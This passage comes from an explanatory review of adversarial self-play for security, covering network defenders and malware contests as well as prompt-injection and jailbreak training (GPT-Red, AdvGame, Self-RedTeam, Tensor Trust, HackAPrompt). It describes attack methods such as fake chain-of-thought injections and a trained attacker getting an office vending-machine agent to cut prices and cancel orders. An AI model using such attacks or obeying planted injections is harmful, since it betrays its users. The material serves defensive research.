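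There is much less evidence from emulation, where real software runs on virtual machines. Saika and colleagues compared only the mix of actions their attackers chose with that of an attacker running on the emulated network. The mixes were similar, but an attacker can choose the right kinds of action in the right proportions and still fail. Saika and colleagues describe working directly in emulation as an open challenge, because exploits may not match the installed software and the results of an action can arrive late. CybORG's developers had earlier moved trained agents from simulation to an emulated network of three machines, and Kunz and colleagues report that about a third of those transfers failed.

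*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of a learned defender outside simulation. The test ran on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for security exercises. This one had 37 machines and belonged to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. An automated attacker had two hours to spread through the network while simulated employees sent emails and opened files. The defender received alerts from ordinary monitoring software and could shut a machine down or cut it off from other parts of the network.

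At each time step, the defender paid a cost:

$$r(t)=\sum_{x\in K_t}\big[C(x)+I(x)\big]+\sum_{x\in D_t}A(x)$$

$K_t$ is the set of machines the attacker has taken, and $D_t$ is the set the defender has shut down. $C$, $I$ and $A$ rate from 1 to 5 how much a machine's confidentiality, integrity and availability matter. The defender loses half a machine's availability rating by cutting it off. For a machine rated 2, 2 and 5, the defender loses 4 points per step by leaving it to the attacker, 5 by shutting it down and 2.5 by cutting it off. Shutting it down is worthwhile only if that stops the attacker from reaching other machines, so a shutdown triggered by a false alarm loses points for no benefit.

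The learned defenders had trained entirely in simulation. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) reports that they trained on 30 variants of the network against three scripted attackers with random starting points. Training two versions of the defender at once took about two hours. One version received only accurate alerts. The other trained with false alarms and missed attacks, each at a rate of 1% for every type of attack step.

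Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 two-hour sessions, and also asked five people with experience of analysing logs to do the defender's job. The table gives the average total cost when simulated employees were active (lower is better). The focused attacker headed for one particular machine by the fastest route, and the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly:

| Defender | Focused attacker | Exploring attacker |
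|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Hand-written rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Learned, accurate alerts in training | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Learned, some wrong alerts in training | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The defender trained with wrong alerts beat the hand-written rule against both attackers, so a response policy learned in simulation can work on real software. The defender trained with accurate alerts stopped the attacker most effectively, but it did worse than the rule overall because it disabled so many machines that its response did more harm than the attack. Against the focused attacker, doing nothing led to less total harm than any automated defence.

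Against the exploring attacker, people did best by a wide margin, mainly because they ignored false alarms. Only five people played, and the better learned defender's results against that attacker varied a lot between sessions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the direction is clear enough. When employees were active, the real monitoring software produced false alerts at a rate of 3.3% per time step for each type of attack step, about three times the rate in the defender's training. A better detector would have helped these response policies more than any refinement of their strategy, but the detector stayed fixed in the game.

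The attacker's choice of strategy affected the results most. Removing some machines had no significant effect, which is encouraging for a defender that will face a changing network. But the test was mild, because Nyberg and colleagues picked the machines to remove from a set of only three, none of which was on the focused attacker's route.

### Language models on both sides

Language models can write their own commands instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions as reinforcement learning agents do, so they can work on a cyber range without a simulator or special training. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) set language-model attackers against language-model defenders in 20 sessions of about six hours each. The defender got a 30-minute head start to secure the network. The attackers won all ten sessions on a company network, but the defenders held out or reached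 a stalemate in all ten on a military network.

The result depended on the network rather than on which of two models defended it. The same group had earlier found that an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours to take over a military network, compared with 4 hours for a company network. The military network's layout may therefore explain much of the defenders' success. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the outcomes, because the attackers had run out of new approaches and were repeating the same scans.

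In eight of the ten company sessions, the attackers took over the defender's own management software and used it to control machines. An attacker in a simulator can do that only if a designer included that action. But both sides in these sessions were finished models that did not train on the results, so the sessions tested attackers and response policies without improving them or any detector.

### Paired agents in industry

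In November 2026, Rice and colleagues knew of no organisation running a response policy learned through reinforcement learning. Companies already automate responses with playbooks, which carry out fixed steps when a particular alert appears. Two large companies have announced paired attacking and defending agents, but these are mainly for finding gaps and writing new detection rules.

Amazon built the first prototype of its system, Autonomous Threat Analysis, at an internal hackathon in August 2024. Attacking agents run real commands on isolated copies of Amazon's systems, and defending agents search the resulting logs to see whether existing rules caught the attack. If a rule missed it, the defending agents write a better one. The logs also prevent a language model from reporting an attack that never ran. A person has to approve each change before it goes live.

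Amazon reports test results for one class of attack, which lets an intruder control a machine remotely. The agents generated 64 variants of it and developed an improved detection rule. Tested on those variants and one hour of records from Amazon's working systems, the rule had a precision of 1.00 (every alarm was right) and a recall of 1.00 (it missed no attacks).

The result is an improved detector, although it is a rule rather than a learned model. Amazon tested the rule on the same variants that the agents had generated to develop it, so the test can't show how the rule would handle attacks the agents didn't think of. The test for false alarms covered only one hour of records, and Amazon doesn't report how many harmless events that hour contained or how the old rule scored. Amazon also says the whole process now takes about four hours instead of weeks, which helps a company respond to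 new attacks but doesn't show how good the rules are.

Amazon says the system uses "adversarial multiagent reinforcement learning", but its description of the process includes no reward and no retraining of the agents. The agents retry failed attacks and revise rules. The rules change from round to round, but it is unclear whether the attacker also improves.

On 1 September 2026, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced SafeMind, which pairs an attacking model called Red Tempest with a defending model called Blue Solano. The company says the system continuously pits the two against each other to improve them. According to NVIDIA (2026), which helped build SafeMind, the two sides play on a simulation of NVIDIA's own network. Red Tempest's agents scout the network, attack it and take over machines. The defending agents watch through CrowdStrike's usual sensors, propose new detections,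 check them and deploy the ones that work. The game is therefore meant to produce a better detector, along with fixes for the weaknesses the attacker finds.

CrowdStrike claims a 29% higher detection rate than leading general-purpose and open models, six times faster remediation, and 99% cost savings. In its announcement, the company doesn't explain how it measured any of these or give a false-positive rate. NVIDIA attributes the accuracy and cost figures for Blue Solano to CrowdStrike's internal evaluations.

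Even if the figures are right, they only compare SafeMind with other companies' models. To show that the game helped, CrowdStrike would have to compare the defender before and after it played, preferably against an attacker it hadn't faced. Blue Solano also learned from CrowdStrike's security data and the work of its incident responders, which could explain its advantage without the game.

The first commercial use of SafeMind was narrower than the announcement suggests, because it involved only the attacker. CrowdStrike initially offered SafeMind through a consulting service in which Red Tempest looks for vulnerabilities in customers' code, and named Blue Solano as a component of future products. CrowdStrike (2026) later announced early access to a second service, in which Red Tempest attacks a customer's network, CrowdStrike proposes patches or new detections, and Red Tempest repeats the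 attack to check that they work. Repeating the attack can confirm that a known route is closed, but showing that the attacker has no other way in would require a new search against the repaired network.

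## How are language models trained against an automated attacker?

Training a language model against an automated attacker works much like training a malware detector, except that the model must also carry out users' tasks. Suppose a user asks an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as a browser or an email account) to summarise some unread emails. One of them contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents to a stranger, and the agent may obey. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses this example to explain prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a model's input to make it follow instructions it should not.

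*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls an injection direct if the user types it to override the developer's instructions, and indirect if it arrives in other people's material, such as an email or a web page. In a jailbreak, a related attack, the user talks a model into giving harmful help it should refuse. Several of the games below train against jailbreaks only. A model can resist a jailbreak by refusing the whole request, but an agent that meets an injection should ignore it and continue its task, so a model that handles one attack well may still handle the other badly.

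Engineers can harden either the language model itself or a guard classifier, which is a separate detection model that screens the language model's inputs or outputs. The classifier only has to label the text, but the language model has to recognise a prompt injection and still finish its task. If it stopped work whenever it encountered an injection, anyone could disable it by sending an email that contained one.

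### Training a guard classifier

*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes DuoGuard, a guard classifier trained to spot harmful text in English, French, German and Spanish. Its opponent, the generator, is a language model without the usual safety training. The generator takes a labelled example and writes eight new versions in a chosen language, each meant to keep the original label. Every version the classifier gets wrong goes into the training data, and the classifier trains again from scratch. The generator then learns from pairs of its own texts, one that fooled the classifier and one that didn't, and becomes more likely to write texts like the first.

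The generator rewrites harmless examples too, so the classifier also learns from innocent text that it had wrongly flagged. Deng and colleagues write the game as

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim p_{\phi}}\left[-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid\tilde{x})\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\phi}\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is a text from the generator $p_{\phi}$, $y$ is its correct label, and the first term is the classifier's loss. The second term penalises the generator for moving away from its starting point, $p_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable $\beta$, the two players' alternating updates provably converge to an equilibrium, whereas Balcan and colleagues' alternating training could cycle forever. But the proof assumes that each player can choose any probability distribution, so the guarantee doesn't cover the real players, which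 are neural networks that learn from samples for a few rounds.

DuoGuard has half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), one-sixteenth as many as LlamaGuard3, another guard classifier. Its average F1 score over six English tests was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for LlamaGuard3, though LlamaGuard3 did better on two of the six. DuoGuard took 16 milliseconds per input, while LlamaGuard3 took 59.

The game brought the largest gains in German and Spanish. English made up 81% of the original training data but only 13% of the examples added in the first round, so some of the improvement may have come from more text in the other languages rather than from harder text.

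A guard classifier that learns from a fixed set of injections can depend heavily on their wording. In *CoDeL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) took 48 injections from a public test and rewrote them by hand to blend in with the agent's task, without changing the attacker's goal. The number that succeeded rose from 4 to 26 against one guard model, from 7 to 16 against another, and from 3 to 10 against a language model trained to ignore injections.

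### Why the reward includes the harmless task

If the defender's reward depended only on resisting attacks, training would push it towards refusing everything, because a model that refuses everything never obeys an attacker. Engineers keep malware detectors from flagging every file by training them on harmless files too. In a language model game, they can include harmless requests or also reward the defender for finishing the task that the attack interrupted.

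Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, give an agent one reward at the end of each task:

| Outcome | Defender's reward |
|---|---|
| Resists the injection and completes the task | +1 |
| Resists the injection but doesn't complete the task | −0.2 |
| Obeys the injection, whether or not it completes the task | −1 |

An agent loses 0.2 points each time it gives up, which encourages it to attempt the task. But giving up can still be the better choice when attacks are strong. If the agent completes a task safely 40% of the time and obeys the injection the other 60%, its average reward is $0.4\times 1+0.6\times(-1)=-0.2$, the same as for giving up. If its safe completion rate falls below 40% and it obeys the injection the rest of the time, giving up earns a higher average reward.

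Yang and colleagues score safety and progress separately at each step. The agent gets 2 points for refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying it. It also gets 1.2 points for advancing the user's task and loses 2.5 for wasting the step. Refusing the injection while advancing the task therefore earns 3.2 points, while refusing it and wasting the step loses 0.5.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, work on jailbreaks, so their harmful and harmless requests arrive separately. A language model acting as judge gives each answer to a harmful request a score $A$ from 0 to 1 for how far it fulfils the harmful goal, and each answer to a harmless request a score $H$ for helpfulness. The defender maximises

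$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\,1-A\,]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\,H\,]$$

A defender that refuses everything does well on the first half and badly on the second.

The attacker earns $A$ and a score $P$ for its own prompt. $P$ is high if the prompt is coherent, keeps to the goal and follows the assigned strategy. An attacker that reasons before it writes also gets a score for reasoning that is brief and committed to the attack, because reasoning often led such models to identify what the task was and hold back. To block cheating, fixed rules give the attacker's prompt a score of zero if its layout suggests the attacker is answering the harmful request itself, and give the defender zero if it answers an English request largely in a non-Latin script, which could confuse the judge.

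The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), generates several attempts at the same goal and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. When there are several scores, Bullwinkel and colleagues put each on the same scale before adding them. Suppose four attacks have $A$ scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and $P$ scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. If the raw scores are added, $P$ hardly matters because it varies much less than $A$. Subtracting each score's average and dividing by its standard deviation turns them into −1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, 1, −1, 1, so both count equally.

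The attacker and defender models take turns training, ten steps at a time. The attacker first trains alone, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones and an untrained attacker would give the defender little to learn from. On one test, the attack success rate averaged 32% without this initial training and 22% with it, though the three runs without it varied a lot.

### One model or two

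*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to make it misleading, and then it answers the rewritten request as the defender. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender gains points for giving a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful request and for answering a harmless one, and the attacker loses the same number. The attacker also gains points for keeping the request's original intent. In both roles the model reasons before it writes, and that reasoning is hidden from the other role.

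Liu and colleagues prove that if a simplified version of this game reaches equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt is safe. The proof assumes that the game is zero-sum, that a plain refusal always scores 0, and that unsafe answers score less. The defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so at equilibrium it must average at least 0. If it answered some prompt unsafely, it would score below 0 on that prompt, so the attacker would switch to it and the players would not be at equilibrium.

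The theorem defines safety by the judge's score, so an answer that the judge wrongly scores as safe still counts as safe. A defender that refuses every request would also meet the guarantee. Nobody has shown that the training reaches an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues started with a version of Meta's Llama model with its safety training removed. On WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded against it 99% of the time. Training only the defender on a fixed set of attacks cut this to 43%, and self-play cut it to 24%. Both models also trained on ordinary conversations. The self-play model answered 81% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, while the model trained on fixed attacks answered 89%, so part of the self-play model's advantage may come from refusing more often.

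A self-play version without private reasoning or the ordinary conversations cut the success rate to 6% but answered only 47% of those harmless requests, even though its reward penalised needless refusals. Such a penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the defender will answer harmless requests.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train the attacker and defender as separate models in a system called AdvGame. They object to using one model for both roles because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe. They also reject the zero-sum reward, in which the attacker gains whenever the defender does badly, because the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. In AdvGame, the attacker wins when the defender helps with a harmful request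 or refuses a harmless one, but only if the attack keeps the meaning of the original request.

The judge in AdvGame picks the better of two answers, which language models do more reliably than giving scores. The training examples come from a running average of recent versions of each model, which smooths out sudden changes.

Paulus et al. and Bullwinkel et al. each hardened the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives attack success rates on four collections of jailbreak prompts, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered. It shows AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel et al.'s system, with its stronger attacker.

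| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in the AdvGame tests | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% | 82.4% |
| Self-RedTeam, in the AdvGame tests | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| Original, in the AdvGRPO tests | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

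The two rows for the original model should match, but they differ by up to 16 percentage points, so the teams must have measured differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues copied the earlier systems' results from Paulus and colleagues and concluded that AdvGRPO answers more harmless requests than AdvGame. The table doesn't support this, because the same gap appears between the original model's two rows. Compared with its own starting point, each system greatly reduced successful attacks and answered almost as many of these harmless requests.

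AdvGame did less well on Llama, where the share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that the model answered fell from 99% to 70%.

Paulus and colleagues also attacked the hardened Qwen model with three published methods not used in its training. Two write readable prompts and revise them after each failure. Their success rates fell from 45% to 7% and from 49% to 10%. The third uses the model's internals to find strings that are often unreadable, and its success rate fell from 62% to 25%. This smaller improvement makes sense because AdvGame trains only against readable attacks.

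To see how much of this came from the game, Paulus and colleagues repeated the training with an attacker that learned to follow the required format but not to attack better. Attacks on WildJailbreak then succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. On HarmBench the rates were closer, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Other changes raised the WildJailbreak rate more, to 30.8% with a judge that scored answers one at a time and to 49.5% without the running average. A learning attacker therefore helped, but a poor judge or unstable training could have outweighed that benefit.

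### Games for agents that use tools

An agent may encounter several injections during one task. In Zhang and colleagues' game, the attacker sees what the agent did after the first injection and can adapt the next one. Each side also trains against saved earlier versions of the other, as in other methods that use past opponents.

After the game, Zhang and colleagues added another stage. They used the saved attackers to attack two stronger language models, kept the sessions in which those models resisted every injection and completed the task, and trained the agent to imitate them. The table gives the results on 1,187 test cases:

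| Training | Attack success rate | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks | 31.0% | 46.7% |
| Game | 25.8% | 54.8% |
| Game, then imitation | 0.2% | 76.2% |

After training with the game alone, a quarter of attacks still succeeded, only five percentage points fewer than after training on fixed attacks. Most of the improvement came with the imitation stage. One of the two models that the agent imitated already resisted all but 0.4% of the same attacks, so part of the improvement came from the agent becoming more like that model.

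The game still contributed to the final result. In a matched experiment, attacks succeeded 15% of the time after imitation without the game. Using the game's attackers to collect the examples lowered the rate to 6%, and also starting from the game-trained agent lowered it to 0.25%.

Zhang and colleagues then froze the finished agent and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59%. This is a better test than repeating old attacks, but the attacker had been trained in the same game as the defender and was built on the same language model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

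Yang and colleagues' attacker isn't trained, but searches a tree of possible injections. A language model suggests new branches, and the search favours injections that succeed and that take the agent several steps to act on. The search statistics carry over from round to round, so the attacker gradually abandons approaches that the agent has learned to resist. This game cut the average attack success rate from 36.4% to 4.2%, and the agent completed 83% of its tasks while under attack, compared with 60% for the best competing defence.

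### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

OpenAI runs the largest of these games. It began with Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. In December 2025 OpenAI described an attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, that could test each prompt injection on a simulated copy of the browser agent before submitting it. The attacker could also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. OpenAI trained the agent on the attacks this attacker found and released the new version to users, but said that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

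GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a language model trained to find injections in many kinds of task. Wallace and colleagues made its practice tasks by taking ones that OpenAI already used to train its models, such as browsing, reading email and writing code, and letting the attacker change part of what the defender reads. The game runs as follows:

1. Pick a task, with its conversation and files, and one of several defenders.
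2. Choose where the attacker may insert text, usually in a tool's output, and give it a goal, such as leaking private data.
3. Let the attacker test drafts on the defender, revise them and submit a final version.
4. Check that the attack is valid. If it isn't, the attacker scores 0.
5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on from that point.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieved its goal, and the defender if it resisted and completed its original task.
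7. Update both models by reinforcement learning, and repeat.

The threat model lets the attacker change only one tool output or a small set of files, and never files that hold the user's trusted instructions. The attacker usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will change, and it can query the defender a limited number of times. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did in response and the probability the defender assigned to each word. Many real attackers would have less information than this.

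The validity checks in the fourth step use both code and language models. They may reject an attack that is too long or doesn't match the format of the tool's output. Without these checks, the attacker could win by changing things that no outsider controls. Checking that altered malware still runs serves the same purpose. A replacement image must keep the facts the user needs, or the defender couldn't finish its task. In jailbreak games, the checks reject, for example, prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to translate it.

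In one test, an attacker with no special training succeeded more often when it revised its attack after each response than when it made the same number of separate attempts.

### Learning attackers and many defenders

Wallace and colleagues tested whether self-play helps against direct injections, using a smaller defender. They trained it against a frozen attacker (a language model that gets instructions but doesn't learn), a frozen attacker that could also test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust to attacks held out of training. Later versions of the learning attacker were also better than earlier ones at beating almost every version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply replacing old attacks with new ones.

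With only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths. In one experiment, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. Many of the attacks that beat one defender failed when the researchers tried them on the other eight, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

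The full training run started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and used it and earlier models as defenders. It took roughly as much computing power as the whole reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model, making it the largest published safety training run of its kind.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, the model it wanted to protect. GPT-5.6 was not a player in the game that trained GPT-Red, so its own training was closer to one round of adversarial training against a very strong attacker than to self-play. But Wallace and colleagues had been adding attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red to the training of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2, so the company was also playing a slower game, with one round per release.

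### What the results measure

OpenAI and Wallace and colleagues report several headline figures, which come from different tests:

| Result | Attacks | Model attacked | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% (people: 13%) | New indirect injections, in a replica of a 2025 contest | GPT-5.1 | Scenarios in which an attack succeeded |
| Under 4% | New indirect injections, in the same replica | GPT-5.6 | Attempts that succeeded |
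| 0.05% | GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of GPT-5.6 | Attempts that succeeded |
| Over 50%, up to 89% | Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |

The 84% shows how strong the attacker is against an older model. The other three figures show how well GPT-5.6 defends itself.

The 84% and 4% in the first two rows are not directly comparable, because one counts scenarios and the other counts attempts. If an attacker makes 25 attempts in each of 100 scenarios and one attempt works in each, only 4% of the attempts succeed, but the attacker has succeeded in every scenario. The difference can be large in practice. Attacks on Zhang and colleagues' agent succeeded in 0.25% of cases when the attacker had one attempt and in 4.97% when it had eight.

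The 0.05% failure rate means that about one direct injection in 2,000 succeeded. It does not cover indirect injections, and it averages attacks of very different strength. Early versions of GPT-Red had discovered an especially strong class of attack called fake chain-of-thought, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. When an attacker that specialised in this class made direct injections, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6 therefore still failed about 4% of the time, roughly 80 times the overall average.

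The held-out tests are the hardest of the four and the most informative about new attacks. Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of work, and all tasks in which an agent writes code. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every held-out test and 89% in the best. Some of the failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues note that mistakes and ambiguities keep any model from reaching 100% in some tests. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* similarly reports that, of some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6.

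These tests changed the attacks or the tasks, but GPT-Red still produced most of the attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human-written attacks saved from the 2025 contest, except one that the grader had wrongly counted as a success. But the people who wrote those attacks were targeting other models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6.

A model could also lower attack success rates by refusing more requests. OpenAI tested for this and reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected.

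### Where people still do better

GPT-Red's lead over people, 84% to 13%, partly reflects its ability to test draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit a single untested attack, and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did best of all. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues add that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it hasn't tried.

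GPT-Red has also succeeded outside its training tasks. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. In a separate test with ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 did equally well on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red solved harder ones.

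Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks spread over several messages. MIT Technology Review reports that it is not good at back-and-forth attacks, which human attackers would find easy. GPT-Red would therefore have produced fewer good examples of such attacks for training GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6's low failure rates may not extend to them.

People have also matched GPT-Red's best-known discovery, the fake chain-of-thought attack. A separate team told the magazine that it developed a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found its version before the team first described theirs publicly, and has updated its paper to acknowledge the team's work.

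Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the magazine that the self-play approach was good and the results looked "very promising", but that human expertise would remain very important. She would like to know where human testing is most needed. OpenAI already combines human and automated testing, for example by giving GPT-Red an attack that a person found and having it search for all the variations.

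## What do contests with human attackers add?

Contests add attacks that no algorithm in the training game produced. People are not always the stronger attackers. In a test by Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. But people can invent moves outside the set that a trained attacker is permitted to use. Contest rules also define success in a way that software can check, so organisers can count evasions and compare detectors that faced the same attackers.

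### The malware contests

Hyrum Anderson, who had led the early ransomware experiment, helped start a malware evasion contest at the DEF CON security conference in August 2019. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants tried to alter 50 malicious Windows files so that each evaded up to three open-source detectors and still worked. They had white-box access to the detectors, including their code and parameters. Each file earned a point for every detector it evaded, so the maximum score was 150. The organisers ran the altered files in a sandbox to check that they behaved like the originals.

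MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, an account by one of the organisers, reports that about 70 people registered for the contest and 11 of them evaded at least one detector. Two contestants reached 150 points, a few hours apart.

SECRET, a research team at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, took second place. The team found editing the malware tedious, so it hid each malicious file whole inside a new program (SECRET, 2020). Training games for Windows malware don't usually allow this, since their moves change a file but don't replace it.

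Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI ran the contest again in 2020 as the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, this time letting contestants submit detectors too. A detector had to flag fewer than 1% of harmless files, miss fewer than 10% of malicious ones and return a result within five seconds. Winners had to publish their methods so that other defenders could learn from them (Microsoft, 2020, *Machine learning security evasion competition 2020 invites researchers to defend and attack*).

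CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that only two teams submitted a valid detector. It describes even that number as lucky, because the organisers had asked volunteers for the kind of working product that companies sell. The organisers added a public detector trained on EMBER data. Attackers knew how this detector worked, but received only verdicts from the other two. If two attackers tied on points, the one who had submitted fewer files for checking won.

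| Detector | Times evaded in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Technical University of Braunschweig (winner) | 65 |
| SECRET | 165 |
| EMBER detector, from the organisers | 270 |

The winning team describes its system in *Against All Odds* (2020). The system combined several kinds of classifier with a stateful defence, which considers earlier submissions when judging a new one. The contest can't show which part helped most, because attackers faced the whole system at once.

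About 60 people registered, but only five evaded any detector, so the ranking depends on the habits of very few attackers. One of them, SECRET, won the attack track and found its own detector easy to beat because it knew how the detector worked. CUJO AI advised future contestants to enter both tracks for this reason.

Before the contest, SECRET tested its detector on 594 altered files from 2019 that had evaded all of that year's detectors, and it caught 88.91% of them. During the contest, live attackers, who could respond to the new detector, evaded it 165 times.

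The contest also showed how heavily a contest's results depend on the check that altered malware still works. A software fault made the platform accept every file during the last five days, including files that crashed. The organisers declared a winner, discovered the fault when they read his solution, and gave first place to SECRET instead.

False alarms were a bigger problem for anyone who wanted to use the detectors. SECRET reports that the detectors flagged most of the harmless files in the Windows system folder, although all three had passed the 1% test. The harmless files in that test must have been easier to classify. SECRET recommends that the organisers measure false positives at every stage of later contests.

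In 2021 more than 120 people registered, and six submitted detectors met the 1% limit. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that attackers evaded the best detectors with less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions, and that nobody achieved a perfect score. That is fewer than 180 submissions, but the leading attackers each got between 25 and 32 files past every detector.

The winner's changes to the contest files made commercial products somewhat less likely to flag them. CUJO AI uploaded ten of the original 2020 files to VirusTotal, where 79% of products flagged them on average, and then uploaded the winner's versions, which 62% flagged. A standard repackaging method that needed no knowledge of any detector lowered the figure to 53%. So the winner's work was aimed closely at the three contest detectors, and a company that trained on it might learn less than the contest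 score suggests.

### Games played with prompts

Language models made such contests much easier to enter, because an attack is ordinary text and nobody has to keep a program running.

In Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023, each player protects an imaginary bank account by writing instructions for a language model. The model must say "access granted" when someone enters the right code and refuse otherwise. Other players try to trick it into granting access or revealing the code, and they take part of the account's balance if they succeed. Because the model must accept the right code, players cannot win with a defence that refuses everything. The reward for completing tasks has the same effect in automated games.

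*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences from the game. The paper used them to build two tests for language models, one with 775 attempts to override a defence and one with 569 attempts to extract the code. It also released a small dataset for training or testing detectors of indirect leaks, where the model hints at the code without stating it. With no training examples, GPT-4 caught 84% of these leaks, and 97% of the responses it flagged were leaks.

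Tensor Trust is also a human version of self-play, because players can read every attack on their account, fix their defence and reuse the attack on someone else. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked this in 563,349 records in *What Victims Take Away*. Within a week, players reused 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but hadn't reached them. When players changed their defence after a defeat, the success rate of close variants of the same attack against them fell by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders. Learning from a successful attack therefore worked for people too, at least against variants of that attack.

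HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition, drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries, who wrote more than 600,000 prompts. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*, describe ten challenges, each of which gave a model an ordinary job such as translation. Players had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. Each success earned

$$\text{score}=m\,d\,(L-|p|)$$

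Here $d$ is the challenge's difficulty from 1 to 10, $|p|$ is the length of the prompt in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $L$ is a fixed allowance. The multiplier $m$ is 2 if the target was ChatGPT and 1 otherwise. In the organisers' example, $L$ is 10,000, so a successful 500-token prompt against ChatGPT at difficulty 3 scores $2\times3\times9{,}500=57{,}000$ points.

Players solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, though the organisers had believed them robust. Nobody solved the last, which allowed only emojis. About 7.7% of players' prompts in the practice area succeeded. Schulhoff and colleagues sorted the attacks into 29 techniques, including a previously unknown class that exploits the limit on how much text a model can handle. They concluded that defences made only of instructions to the model don't work. They also suggested that simple detectors based on word frequencies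 might spot attacks without being open to prompt injection themselves, but warned that attackers could study the same frequencies.

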